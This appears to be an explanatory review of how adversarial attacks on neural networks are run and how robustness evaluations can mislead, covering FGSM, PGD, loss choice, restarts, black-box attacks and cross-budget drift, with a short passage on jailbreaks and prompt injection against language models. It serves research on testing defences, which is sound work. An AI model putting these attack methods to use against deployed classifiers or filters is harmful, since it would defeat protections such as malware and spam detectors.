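# What repeated adversarial attacks show about the robustness of neural networks, and what they cannot show

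## Adversarial examples, and what a failed attack does and does not show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Much of the research concerns neural networks that classify photographs, but spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness, and language models have a version of it. To measure a model's robustness, researchers attack it by repeatedly altering each input and checking the model's answer, then count how many inputs it still gets right. People have often read too much into that count. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of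 testing defences.

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. They chose the direction of each change using the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the network's error rises as each pixel value changes. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

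Goodfellow and colleagues explained the large effect of such small changes as the sum of many tiny effects. In a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can move every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This changes the sum by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so changing each by only 0.01 shifts the sum by 1,200 × m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same arithmetic to apply.

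Harmful changes to an input can be very rare among random ones and still be easy to find by following the gradient, so testers need attacks and cannot rely on random noise alone. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a real gibbon. A test therefore needs a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. It usually also specifies whether the attacker's goal is any wrong answer or a particular one. Carlini and colleagues argued that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

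For images, the size of a change is usually measured with a *norm*, which expresses the whole change as one number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. In the 200-by-200 image, with values running from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 to every value has an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 3.5. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has a size of 1 in both norms. The single-value change is therefore a hundred times as large as the other in the l-infinity norm, but less than a third as large in the l2 norm.

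The *perturbation size*, ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the threat model allows in the chosen norm. A common choice is an l-infinity limit of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that at an l-infinity limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

Norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) showed in their textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that shifting a picture by one pixel can produce a very large l2 distance even though nobody notices the change. Carlini and colleagues conceded that norm-based threat models are highly limited, but argued that a model that cannot withstand even small l-infinity changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. A model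 that does withstand them may still be fooled by a rotation or a sticker.

A *white-box* attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs. Mucsányi and colleagues doubted that many real attackers work white-box on digital images, since anyone with that much access could change the prediction directly. Researchers usually run white-box tests to probe the worst case, a reason that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also gave in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker under the same limits, but one that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box attacker.

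For a fixed threat model, the usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack. Inputs that the model got wrong before any attack also count as errors.

The counterparts of adversarial examples in language models are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output, and prompt injections, which exploit the way an application joins untrusted text to its trusted instructions. Researchers usually measure both by *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of targets on which the attack achieves its goal.

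### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model is robust on an image x with correct label y if it classifies every altered image x′ within ε of x as y. A single misclassified image in this enormous set disproves robustness on x. A failed attack has tried perhaps a few thousand images from the set, so it shows only that this search, with these settings, found no misclassified image. Carlini and colleagues called robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Only a mathematical proof that covers the whole set, known as certified robustness, shows this directly.

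The classic case is defensive distillation, a training method that could be applied to almost any network. In its designers' tests, it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each of three ways of measuring distance, and they succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The distilled networks still had errors that the earlier attacks had failed to find.

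A failed attack is some evidence that an image is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if an adversarial example existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an image has an adversarial example within ε. If the attack finds existing adversarial examples nine times in ten, its failure raises the probability that the image is safe from 50% to 91%. If it finds them one time in ten, the probability rises to only 53%. Nobody knows this detection rate for a new defence. The old attacks had worked 95% of the time on ordinary networks, and anyone who assumed the same rate for distilled networks would have wrongly concluded that almost every image was safe.

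Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it counts every image that the attack failed to break, including any that another allowed change would break. The size of the gap depends on the attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, warned that a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can make a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) made the same complaint about AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind that benchmark's rankings, because a high score may come from either a strong defence or a weak attack and the procedure offers no way to tell which.

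For language models, a measured ASR is a lower bound rather than an upper one, because it counts the attacker's successes. If the outputs are judged correctly, a better attacker would achieve at least that rate against the same targets. Vassilev and colleagues cautioned that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

### Two attacks on the same thousand images

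Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of a tester's 1,000 images before any attack. The tester then runs two attacks, A and B, under the same threat model.

| Attack | Images broken | Still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| A | 300 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 350 | 550 | 55% |
| A and B, image by image | 420 | 480 | 48% |

It would be easy to report 55%, the result of the more successful attack. But a real attacker does not have to settle on one method for all images. Of the 900, 230 fell to both attacks, 70 only to A and 120 only to B, which makes 420 that fell to at least one. The right figure is the worst case for each input: an image counts as robust only if it survived everything. Both Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended reporting it this way. The separate totals are not enough to work it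 out. Had B broken every image that A broke, the combined figure would have stayed at 55%, and had the two attacks no image in common it would have dropped to 25%, so the tester has to keep a record for each image. (In practice, Carlini and colleagues noted, the best single attack often comes very close to the combined figure. The seven-point gap here is on the large side.)

The true robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is therefore at most 48%, and could be as low as zero. If the tester adds a third attack, this upper bound can fall or stay the same. It cannot rise, because the 420 altered images already found still fool the model, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The model might correctly classify 70% of the images under the third attack alone, but that would only show how well that attack works.

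The result also has sampling error, which doesn't depend on how good the attacks are. The 1,000 images are a sample from a larger population of similar images. For a result near 48%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000), or about 3 points either way, so the model would probably still classify between 45% and 51% of the whole population correctly after attacks A and B. Testing 10,000 images would shrink the margin to about 1 point, but it wouldn't help find the errors that both attacks missed. The margin also applies only to the result of these two attacks. Someone who reports the model's robustness as "48%, plus or minus 3" is claiming a lower limit of 45%, for which there is no evidence.

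*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objected to the worst-case count itself, because a defence might remove nearly all the harmful changes around every image and still score 0%, the same as no defence. A defence that makes half the images safe and does nothing for the other half would score far better. The objection is fair when the concern is accidental error or an attacker who can make only a few attempts. It is weaker when the attacker can follow gradients, because one remaining error per image may be enough. A tester also cannot conclude that few harmful changes remain because a model survives weak attacks and fails only against strong ones, an approach the same paper considered and called naive.

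### Steps, restarts, attempts and rounds

Researchers use the word "repeated" for several different things. A *step* is one update of the input within a single run of an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, takes many steps along the gradient and returns the input to the allowed region after each one. A *restart* is a new run of the same attack on the same input from another starting point, so ten runs of 100 steps make 1,000 updates to copies of one image. An *attempt* is one try at a target, such as sending a language model one prompt and having a judge score the answer. ASR@N is the attack success rate when the attacker gets N attempts per target. A *round* is a full cycle in which researchers attack a model, change it in response, and attack it again.

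Steps, restarts and attempts all count towards the *attack budget*, which is the computation, queries or tries an attacker may use. ε sets the size of the region to search, and the budget limits how long the attacker can search it. As long as the model stays the same and the tester keeps every success, a bigger budget can add to the list of broken inputs but never shorten it. Another round of retraining changes the model, so old adversarial examples may no longer work and the old upper bound no longer applies. If a model scored 48% under attack before retraining, its true robust accuracy may now be higher, or the same attack may just have more trouble finding adversarial examples.

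Attacks also differ in how closely they are tailored to the defence. A *static* attack is a fixed set of inputs prepared before the defence was known. A *generic* attack is an algorithm that the tester runs unchanged on the defended model. An *adaptive* attack is one redesigned to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works.

A failed attack is the weakest evidence of robustness when the attack is static or generic. As Carlini and colleagues pointed out, researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings against older defences, so they may well work poorly against a new one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likened a final adaptive attack to a model's final evaluation on its test data. If the designers change the defence after that, they need a new attack from someone who knows the new version.

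## How an iterated attack searches for an error

Most attacks on image classifiers search for an adversarial example by optimisation. A *loss* is a number that rises as a network's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it, within the limits of the threat model. For a large network, the loss has many peaks and flat stretches across the images the threat model allows, and no attack is guaranteed to find the highest point.

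### One step

The panda that became a gibbon came from the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes a single step. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss on image x with correct label y, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. Keeping only the signs makes sense under an l-infinity limit, because each value may move by up to ε no matter how far the others have moved. Under an l2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, so the pixels that most affect the loss move furthest.

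If the loss rose in a straight line, this one step would be the best possible attack. Take a classifier with two inputs, a and b, that answers "yes" whenever the score 2a − b − 0.6 is positive. At the point (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.2. If "yes" is correct, the *margin*, the amount by which the correct answer is ahead, is also 0.2. An attacker who lowers a by ε and raises b by ε cuts the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε, the largest cut possible when each input can change by at most ε. The answer therefore flips at any ε above 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

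With ε = 0.1, the step moves the input to (0.4, 0.3), where the score is −0.1, and the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.05, the step moves it to (0.45, 0.25), where the score is still 0.05, and the attack fails. This failure proves robustness, because the step is the most damaging change allowed.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that no attack on logistic regression, which classifies an input using a weighted sum, can cause more errors than FGSM at the same ε. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The model's true robust accuracy at that ε is therefore about 1%.

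### Many steps

On a neural network, the gradient at the original image gives the slope at that image only. Halfway to the edge of the allowed region, the loss may rise fastest in some other direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is usually a fraction of ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the allowed region if the step has carried it outside. Under an l-infinity limit, this only means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to exactly ε away. The attacker also clips each value to the range of a real image. If a pixel starts at 0.98 and ε is 0.03, for instance, projection allows anything from 0.95 to 1.01, and clipping lowers the top of that range to 1. (Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack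 climbs the loss. It descends only in the sense that it lowers the negative of the loss.)

Iterated versions of FGSM already existed when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test. They started each run from a random point in the allowed region, so different runs may end at different points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical recent set-up, with 20 steps of ε/4 from each of three random starts, and kept the worst outcome.

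A small example with a curved margin shows why an attack uses extra steps and starts. Let the attacker change two quantities, u and v, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and let the margin be 1 − u − 3uv. The original image is at (0, 0), where the margin is 1, and the attacker wants to bring the margin below zero. At (0, 0), raising u lowers the margin, but changing v has no effect because v appears only in a term multiplied by u, which is zero there. FGSM takes one full-size step to (0.5, 0), where the margin is still 0.5, so the attack fails.

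Steps of 0.25 do better:

| Step | Position | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.125 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 |

After the first step, u is positive, so raising v now also lowers the margin, and the attack starts to change both u and v. In the third step, projection keeps u at 0.5 while v continues to rise. The gain comes more from recomputing the gradient than from taking shorter steps, since a second full-size step from (0.5, 0) would also have reached the corner.

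The starting point matters too. At (−0.4, −0.4) the margin is 0.92, and the gradient points towards lower values of both u and v. The attack moves to the corner (−0.5, −0.5), where the margin is 0.75, and stays there however many steps it takes, because every small move back into the square raises the margin. With very short steps, every start with u + v below −1/3 ends in this corner, and those starts make up 2/9 of the square. One random start would therefore fail 22% of the time, but three independent starts would all fail only about 1% of the time. The errors fill about 0.9% of the square, so random guessing would take about 110 tries on average to hit one.

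Repeated steps have the same advantage against real networks. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) attacked a small undefended network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At an ε of 0.02, accuracy was almost the same under both methods, at 97.67% for FGSM and 97.58% for 20 steps of PGD. At an ε of 0.15, it was 60.20% for FGSM and 32.47% for PGD. The slope at the centre of the region becomes a worse guide as the region grows.

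A poorly chosen step size can remove this advantage. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, so if ε is 0.3 the attack may never reach the edge of the region, which FGSM reaches in one step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) described such a case with cybersecurity classifiers, where PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01 but grew stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM from about 0.05. If the steps are too long, the attack may keep jumping over a peak. Later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

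### What the attack tries to raise

An attacker must also choose which loss function to optimize. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. An *untargeted* attack raises this loss and accepts any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack picks a particular wrong class and lowers the cross-entropy for that class. Another option is a *margin loss*, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image.

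An attack that uses cross-entropy can stall when the network is very confident. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The correct class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and each wrong class has its own probability as its weight. If p is almost 1, all these weights are almost 0. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so they still work when it is small. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough gradient rounds to exactly zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the input.

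Suppose the correct logit leads its only rival by 5, which gives the rival a probability of about 0.7%. If every logit is multiplied by 100, the network classifies every image as before, but the lead becomes 500 and the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero and the attack stops changing the image. The gradient of the margin loss becomes 100 times larger but keeps the same signs.

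Defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to stop nearly every attack, had much the same effect. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) added up the sizes of the logits and found an average total of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. With logits this large, several older attacks had failed because their gradients rounded to zero. But FGSM still failed after a correction for the scale of the logits, and Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why.

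Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 81.30% accuracy before any attack. Their version of PGD reduced this to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a targeted loss based on the margin. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective. Like cross-entropy, a plain margin loss depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divided theirs by another difference between logits, which cancels the scale.

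When the logits are of ordinary size, cross-entropy can be the better choice. On one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps with a margin loss reduced it to 46.8%. Running both takes little compute.

Targeted attacks can be useful even when any wrong answer counts as a success. An untargeted margin attack pushes the input towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it may fail to reach that class when it could have reached another. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack from five random starts with runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 and two other photograph datasets, the targeted runs found more errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one network, measured robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted runs. On MNIST, the untargeted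 attack usually did slightly better.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD search for an error within a given ε. A *minimum-norm* attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error. In the straight-line example, the smallest change is 0.067 in the l-infinity norm and about 0.089 in the l2 norm. The l2 change lowers a by 0.08 and raises b by 0.04.

For a network no such formula exists. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack became the model for later ones, took the problem from earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues and gave it a form that ordinary optimisation methods could handle. They minimised

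size of the change + c × f(altered image)

where f is zero or less exactly when the network gives the target answer. The constant c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the search prefers to leave the image alone. If it is too large, the search rushes to the wrong answer and makes a bigger change than necessary. They tried 20 values of c for each image by repeated halving of the range, and ran up to 10,000 steps for each value.

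They also tried seven versions of the loss f. With a randomly chosen target class on MNIST, attacks using cross-entropy changed the image by an average l2 distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for attacks using the margin between logits. They attributed the difference to the gradient of a loss based on probabilities, which is about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

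The search produces a distance for each image, which is more informative than a yes or no. On CIFAR-10, the average change that Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack needed was 0.60 for a distilled network and 0.33 for an ordinary one. The gap may mean that distillation made errors somewhat harder to reach, or that the attack worked less well on the distilled network. Scionis and colleagues explained that each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better search might find a smaller change.

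With these distances, one set of runs also gives robust accuracy at every ε. If the attack returns distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for three images, measured robust accuracy is two in three at an ε of 0.03 and one in three at 0.06.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who sees only the network's outputs can still search step by step. If the outputs include a score for each class, a simple method is to make a random change, keep it if the margin falls, and otherwise undo it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to build a strong attack. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes, each colour channel shifted up or down by ε. It then repeatedly shifts a random square patch by +ε or −ε in each channel. The patches start large and shrink, much as a gradient attack might shorten its steps.

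The attack uses squares because image networks process a picture through small square filters, so a square patch of one colour can push many filters the same way at once. Against an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack needed 73 queries on average at an ε of 0.05, with a failure rate of 0.0% within a limit of 10,000 queries. A version that changed scattered pixels, each in its own direction, needed 401 queries on average.

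Many commercial services return only a label, which gives the attacker much less information. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually leave the label as it was, so the attacker can't tell whether they bring the image closer to an error. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts with an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original. Each round makes a random sideways move, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and then a small move inwards. The attack keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong, and it shortens its sideways moves when far fewer than half of them keep the wrong label.

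The result is a minimum-norm attack that needs no gradients or scores. On one ImageNet network, its typical squared change was about half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack at default settings, and about one and a half times that of the best gradient attack in the comparison. It needs a great many queries because it does not use most of the information in past answers.

Some attacks choose a direction from the original image and measure how far along it the label changes. This distance varies smoothly enough with direction for the attacker to improve the direction little by little. To check whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker tests it at the current distance. If the label is still wrong there, the new direction reaches an error at the same distance or sooner, so one query gives the sign of the distance's slope. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the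 Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, improved this search with momentum, which carries part of each earlier move into the next. Their method needed fewer queries than 13 other attacks.

### Can PGD stand for every gradient attack?

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD could stand in for all *first-order* attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the region, so the runs had found many separate peaks in the loss, but the peaks for each image were nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher peaks, and that a network that withstands PGD would therefore withstand all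 first-order attacks. The networks they trained on PGD examples did hold up against the other attacks they tried.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks might still exist. If only one random start in a million leads to such a peak, 100,000 starts will miss it about nine times in ten. Even among peaks of similar height, a small difference in loss can decide whether the network's answer is right or wrong. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps each.

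Later attacks found a few more errors in these networks. Croce and Hein lowered the reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The conjecture was therefore fairly accurate for the kind of network that Mądry and colleagues studied. It fails as a general rule, because the CIFAR-10 defence that kept 79.67% accuracy under one loss kept only 41.16% under another, and both attacks were first-order.

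The argument also doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under an l2 limit of 2.5, although it had been trained to resist l-infinity changes. PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one random start and 36.0% with 100. A single run of Square Attack, which has less access to the network, left 2.4%. PGD had missed many errors because it followed the network's gradients. Gradients were much more useful under the l-infinity limit of 0.3 used in training, where Square Attack with 50 restarts left 88.25% and the best white-box result was 88.13%.

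## How results change with more steps and restarts

Measured robust accuracy depends on when the tester stops the attack. Carlini and colleagues advised plotting attack success against the number of steps and continuing until the curve levels off. As a quick check, they suggested doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. At an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expected most white-box attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, although they knew of a case that took a million. A level curve shows that this search has stopped improving, but there may still be errors that it cannot find.

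### What a tester can record

PGD produces a new image at every step, but most tests keep only the final result. Durgule recorded the loss at each step, the *first failing step*, at which the network first gives a wrong answer, and the *gradient alignment*, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps. Gradient alignment is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the attack partly reverses direction.

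If a tester records the step at which each image first fails, a single run shows how many images survive at every smaller number of steps. For example, if four images first fail at steps 1, 1, 4 and 12 and a fifth lasts all 20 steps, three images survive a 1-step attack, two survive 4 steps and one survives 12. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used a similar measure for models that take both images and text, reporting how many PGD steps a successful attack needed.

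The count of broken images is right only if it includes every image that fooled the network at any step. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even when an earlier one had succeeded and the last one had not. This can make a longer attack look weaker than a shorter one.

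Pintor and colleagues also defined "levelled off" numerically. They tracked the best loss so far and measured how much of the run's total improvement came in the last 10 steps. If the share was 1% or more, they judged the attack unfinished. For example, if an attack improves the loss by 4 over 100 steps, including an improvement of 0.1 in the last 10, the share is 2.5% and the tester should run more steps.

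An attack can also level off because it is stuck. In the earlier example with the margin 1 − u − 3uv, the run from (−0.4, −0.4) would have a flat curve even though the opposite corner contained an error. One check that Pintor and colleagues proposed is to remove the limit on the size of the change. The attack can then turn the picture into anything, including a real image of another class, so if it still fails, something is wrong with the search. But this check would miss the stuck run in the example, because an unlimited attack would continue past the corner and find an error further out.

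### Flat curves that hid errors

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers re-tested a defence that combined several networks, trained so that their wrong answers would differ. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 0.01, using attacks of 10 steps. The researchers strengthened the attack bit by bit:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
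|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| More than 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

Each of the original steps was a tenth of ε, so ten of them could barely reach the edge of the allowed region. More and larger steps fixed this, and accuracy levelled off at 10%. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the defence kept 10% accuracy, but another attack reduced it to zero. That attack starts from a misclassified image and works inwards towards the original, as the Boundary Attack does.

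Restarts can lower a network's measured accuracy even when extra steps barely change it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, a method called *adversarial training*. Its accuracy was 57.4% under the standard attack and 57.2% under 100 steps with no restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and measured 52.9%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 3 points, so it may explain some of the 4.3-point gap but probably not all of it.

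The curve over restarts can also look flat too soon. Suppose 5% of the test images have errors that only one run in a hundred finds. Ten restarts would break 9.6% of those images, and twenty would break 18.2%. Doubling the restarts would therefore lower measured accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, which many testers would treat as no change, while errors on another 4.1% of the test images remained unfound. A thousand restarts would find nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues recommended at least 10 random starts, which is enough for errors that one run in three or four finds but not for errors this rare.

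*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports a defence that lost very little accuracy between 100 and 1,000 attack steps and held up under restarts. The paper took this as a sign that the defence had no gradient masking, a fault that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. This reads too much into the plateau, because masking could produce the same flat curve if the gradients were still useless to the attacker after more steps.

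That defence also adds randomness to its answers, which makes restarts harder to interpret. It will eventually reject even an unaltered image if a tester submits the image often enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes another randomised defence that misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image twenty times produces at least one error 64% of the time. A single error from such a model therefore proves little, and the tester needs to estimate how often the model misclassifies each altered image.

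### Forty-two encoders at 10 and 200 steps

If short attacks overstated every model's robustness by the same amount, they would still rank the models correctly. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other systems to use. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the combined model with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD. Both attacks used the same 994 images, an l2 limit of 0.25, and five runs at each of two step sizes.

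Huang and colleagues measured *survival* among the images that a model classified correctly before the attack. An image survived if its correct class still scored higher than the class that originally ranked second. Survival differs slightly from robust accuracy, which also counts the model's original mistakes as errors and treats an attack as successful if any wrong class scores highest. When they compared the correct class with every other class instead, they got nearly the same results.

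ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, fell from 60.1% survival at 10 steps to 8.4% at 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller network of the same type that learned its features without labels, lost only 2.0 points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. Survival at 10 steps did not predict the later loss (the rank correlation was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship). A 500-step attack reduced ViT-B/16's survival further, to 5.9%, so the 200-step attack had missed some of its errors.

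Huang and colleagues found a much better predictor, which they called *drift*, in the records of the same 10-step attack. To calculate it, they took four numbers for each image:

- M, the margin before the attack
- P, the drop in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts for the best single step
- D₁, the drop that this single step actually causes
- Dₖ, the largest drop found by the k-step attack or the single step

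They then divided by P, so that models with differently scaled outputs could be compared:

slack = M / P

shortfall = (P − D₁) / P

drift = (Dₖ − D₁) / P

*Margin slack* is the size of the original margin relative to the predicted drop. *One-step shortfall* is how far the single step falls below its prediction, and drift is how much further the iterated attack gets than the single step. From these definitions, M equals slack × P and Dₖ equals (1 − shortfall + drift) × P. The margin left after the attack is M − Dₖ, and dividing it by P gives

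m = slack + shortfall − 1 − drift

The model still classifies the image correctly if m is above zero. The original image and the single step determine the slack and the shortfall, so more steps can reduce m further only through drift.

In the example with the margin 1 − u − 3uv, M is 1 at the original image. The gradient predicts that the best single step will lower the margin by P = 0.5, so the slack is 2. The step lowers it by exactly that amount, so the shortfall is 0. After two steps of PGD the margin has dropped by 0.875, which makes the drift 0.75 and m = 2 + 0 − 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the image is still classified correctly. After the third step the total drop is 1.25, the drift is 1.5 and m is −0.5. Multiplying m by P gives the actual margin, −0.25, so the image is now misclassified.

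Two images can reach the same m in very different ways:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the attack (M) | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted one-step drop (P) | 2 | 2 |
| Actual one-step drop (D₁) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Drop after 10 steps (D₁₀) | 2 | 2 |
| Slack | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortfall | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Drift | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both images are still classified correctly after the attack, with a margin of 1. For image A, the first gradient gave a useful direction and the later steps added little. For image B, the single step achieved almost nothing, and the attack reached the same margin by finding other directions. It may well find more if it continues. Huang and colleagues checked this explanation on 600 altered images and found that drift was strongly correlated with the gain from moving at right angles to the first gradient (rank correlation 0.982).

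Across the 42 encoders, median drift at 10 steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the loss of survival between 10 and 200 steps. Many of the encoders are closely related, and when Huang and colleagues allowed for that, the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95, so the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain. The relationship also held for 11 encoders outside the original set (+0.882) and for an l-infinity version of the test (+0.819). Dividing by P strengthened the correlation, which was only +0.580 for the raw difference between the 10-step and one-step drops.

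Drift can be used to save computation. The 10-step attacks on the whole set took 2.15 GPU-hours and the 200-step attacks took 41.03. (An appendix describes these figures as a range of GPU-hours per encoder, but their ratio of 19 is about what we would expect from 20 times as many steps.) Suppose a tester can run the long attack on only 11 encoders and wants to find those that lose at least 20 points. The 11 with the most drift were all among the 17 that lost that much. The 11 with the highest 10-step survival included only five of those 17, about as many as a random choice would. Drift helps the tester choose which encoders to attack, but getting a usable score still requires the long attack.

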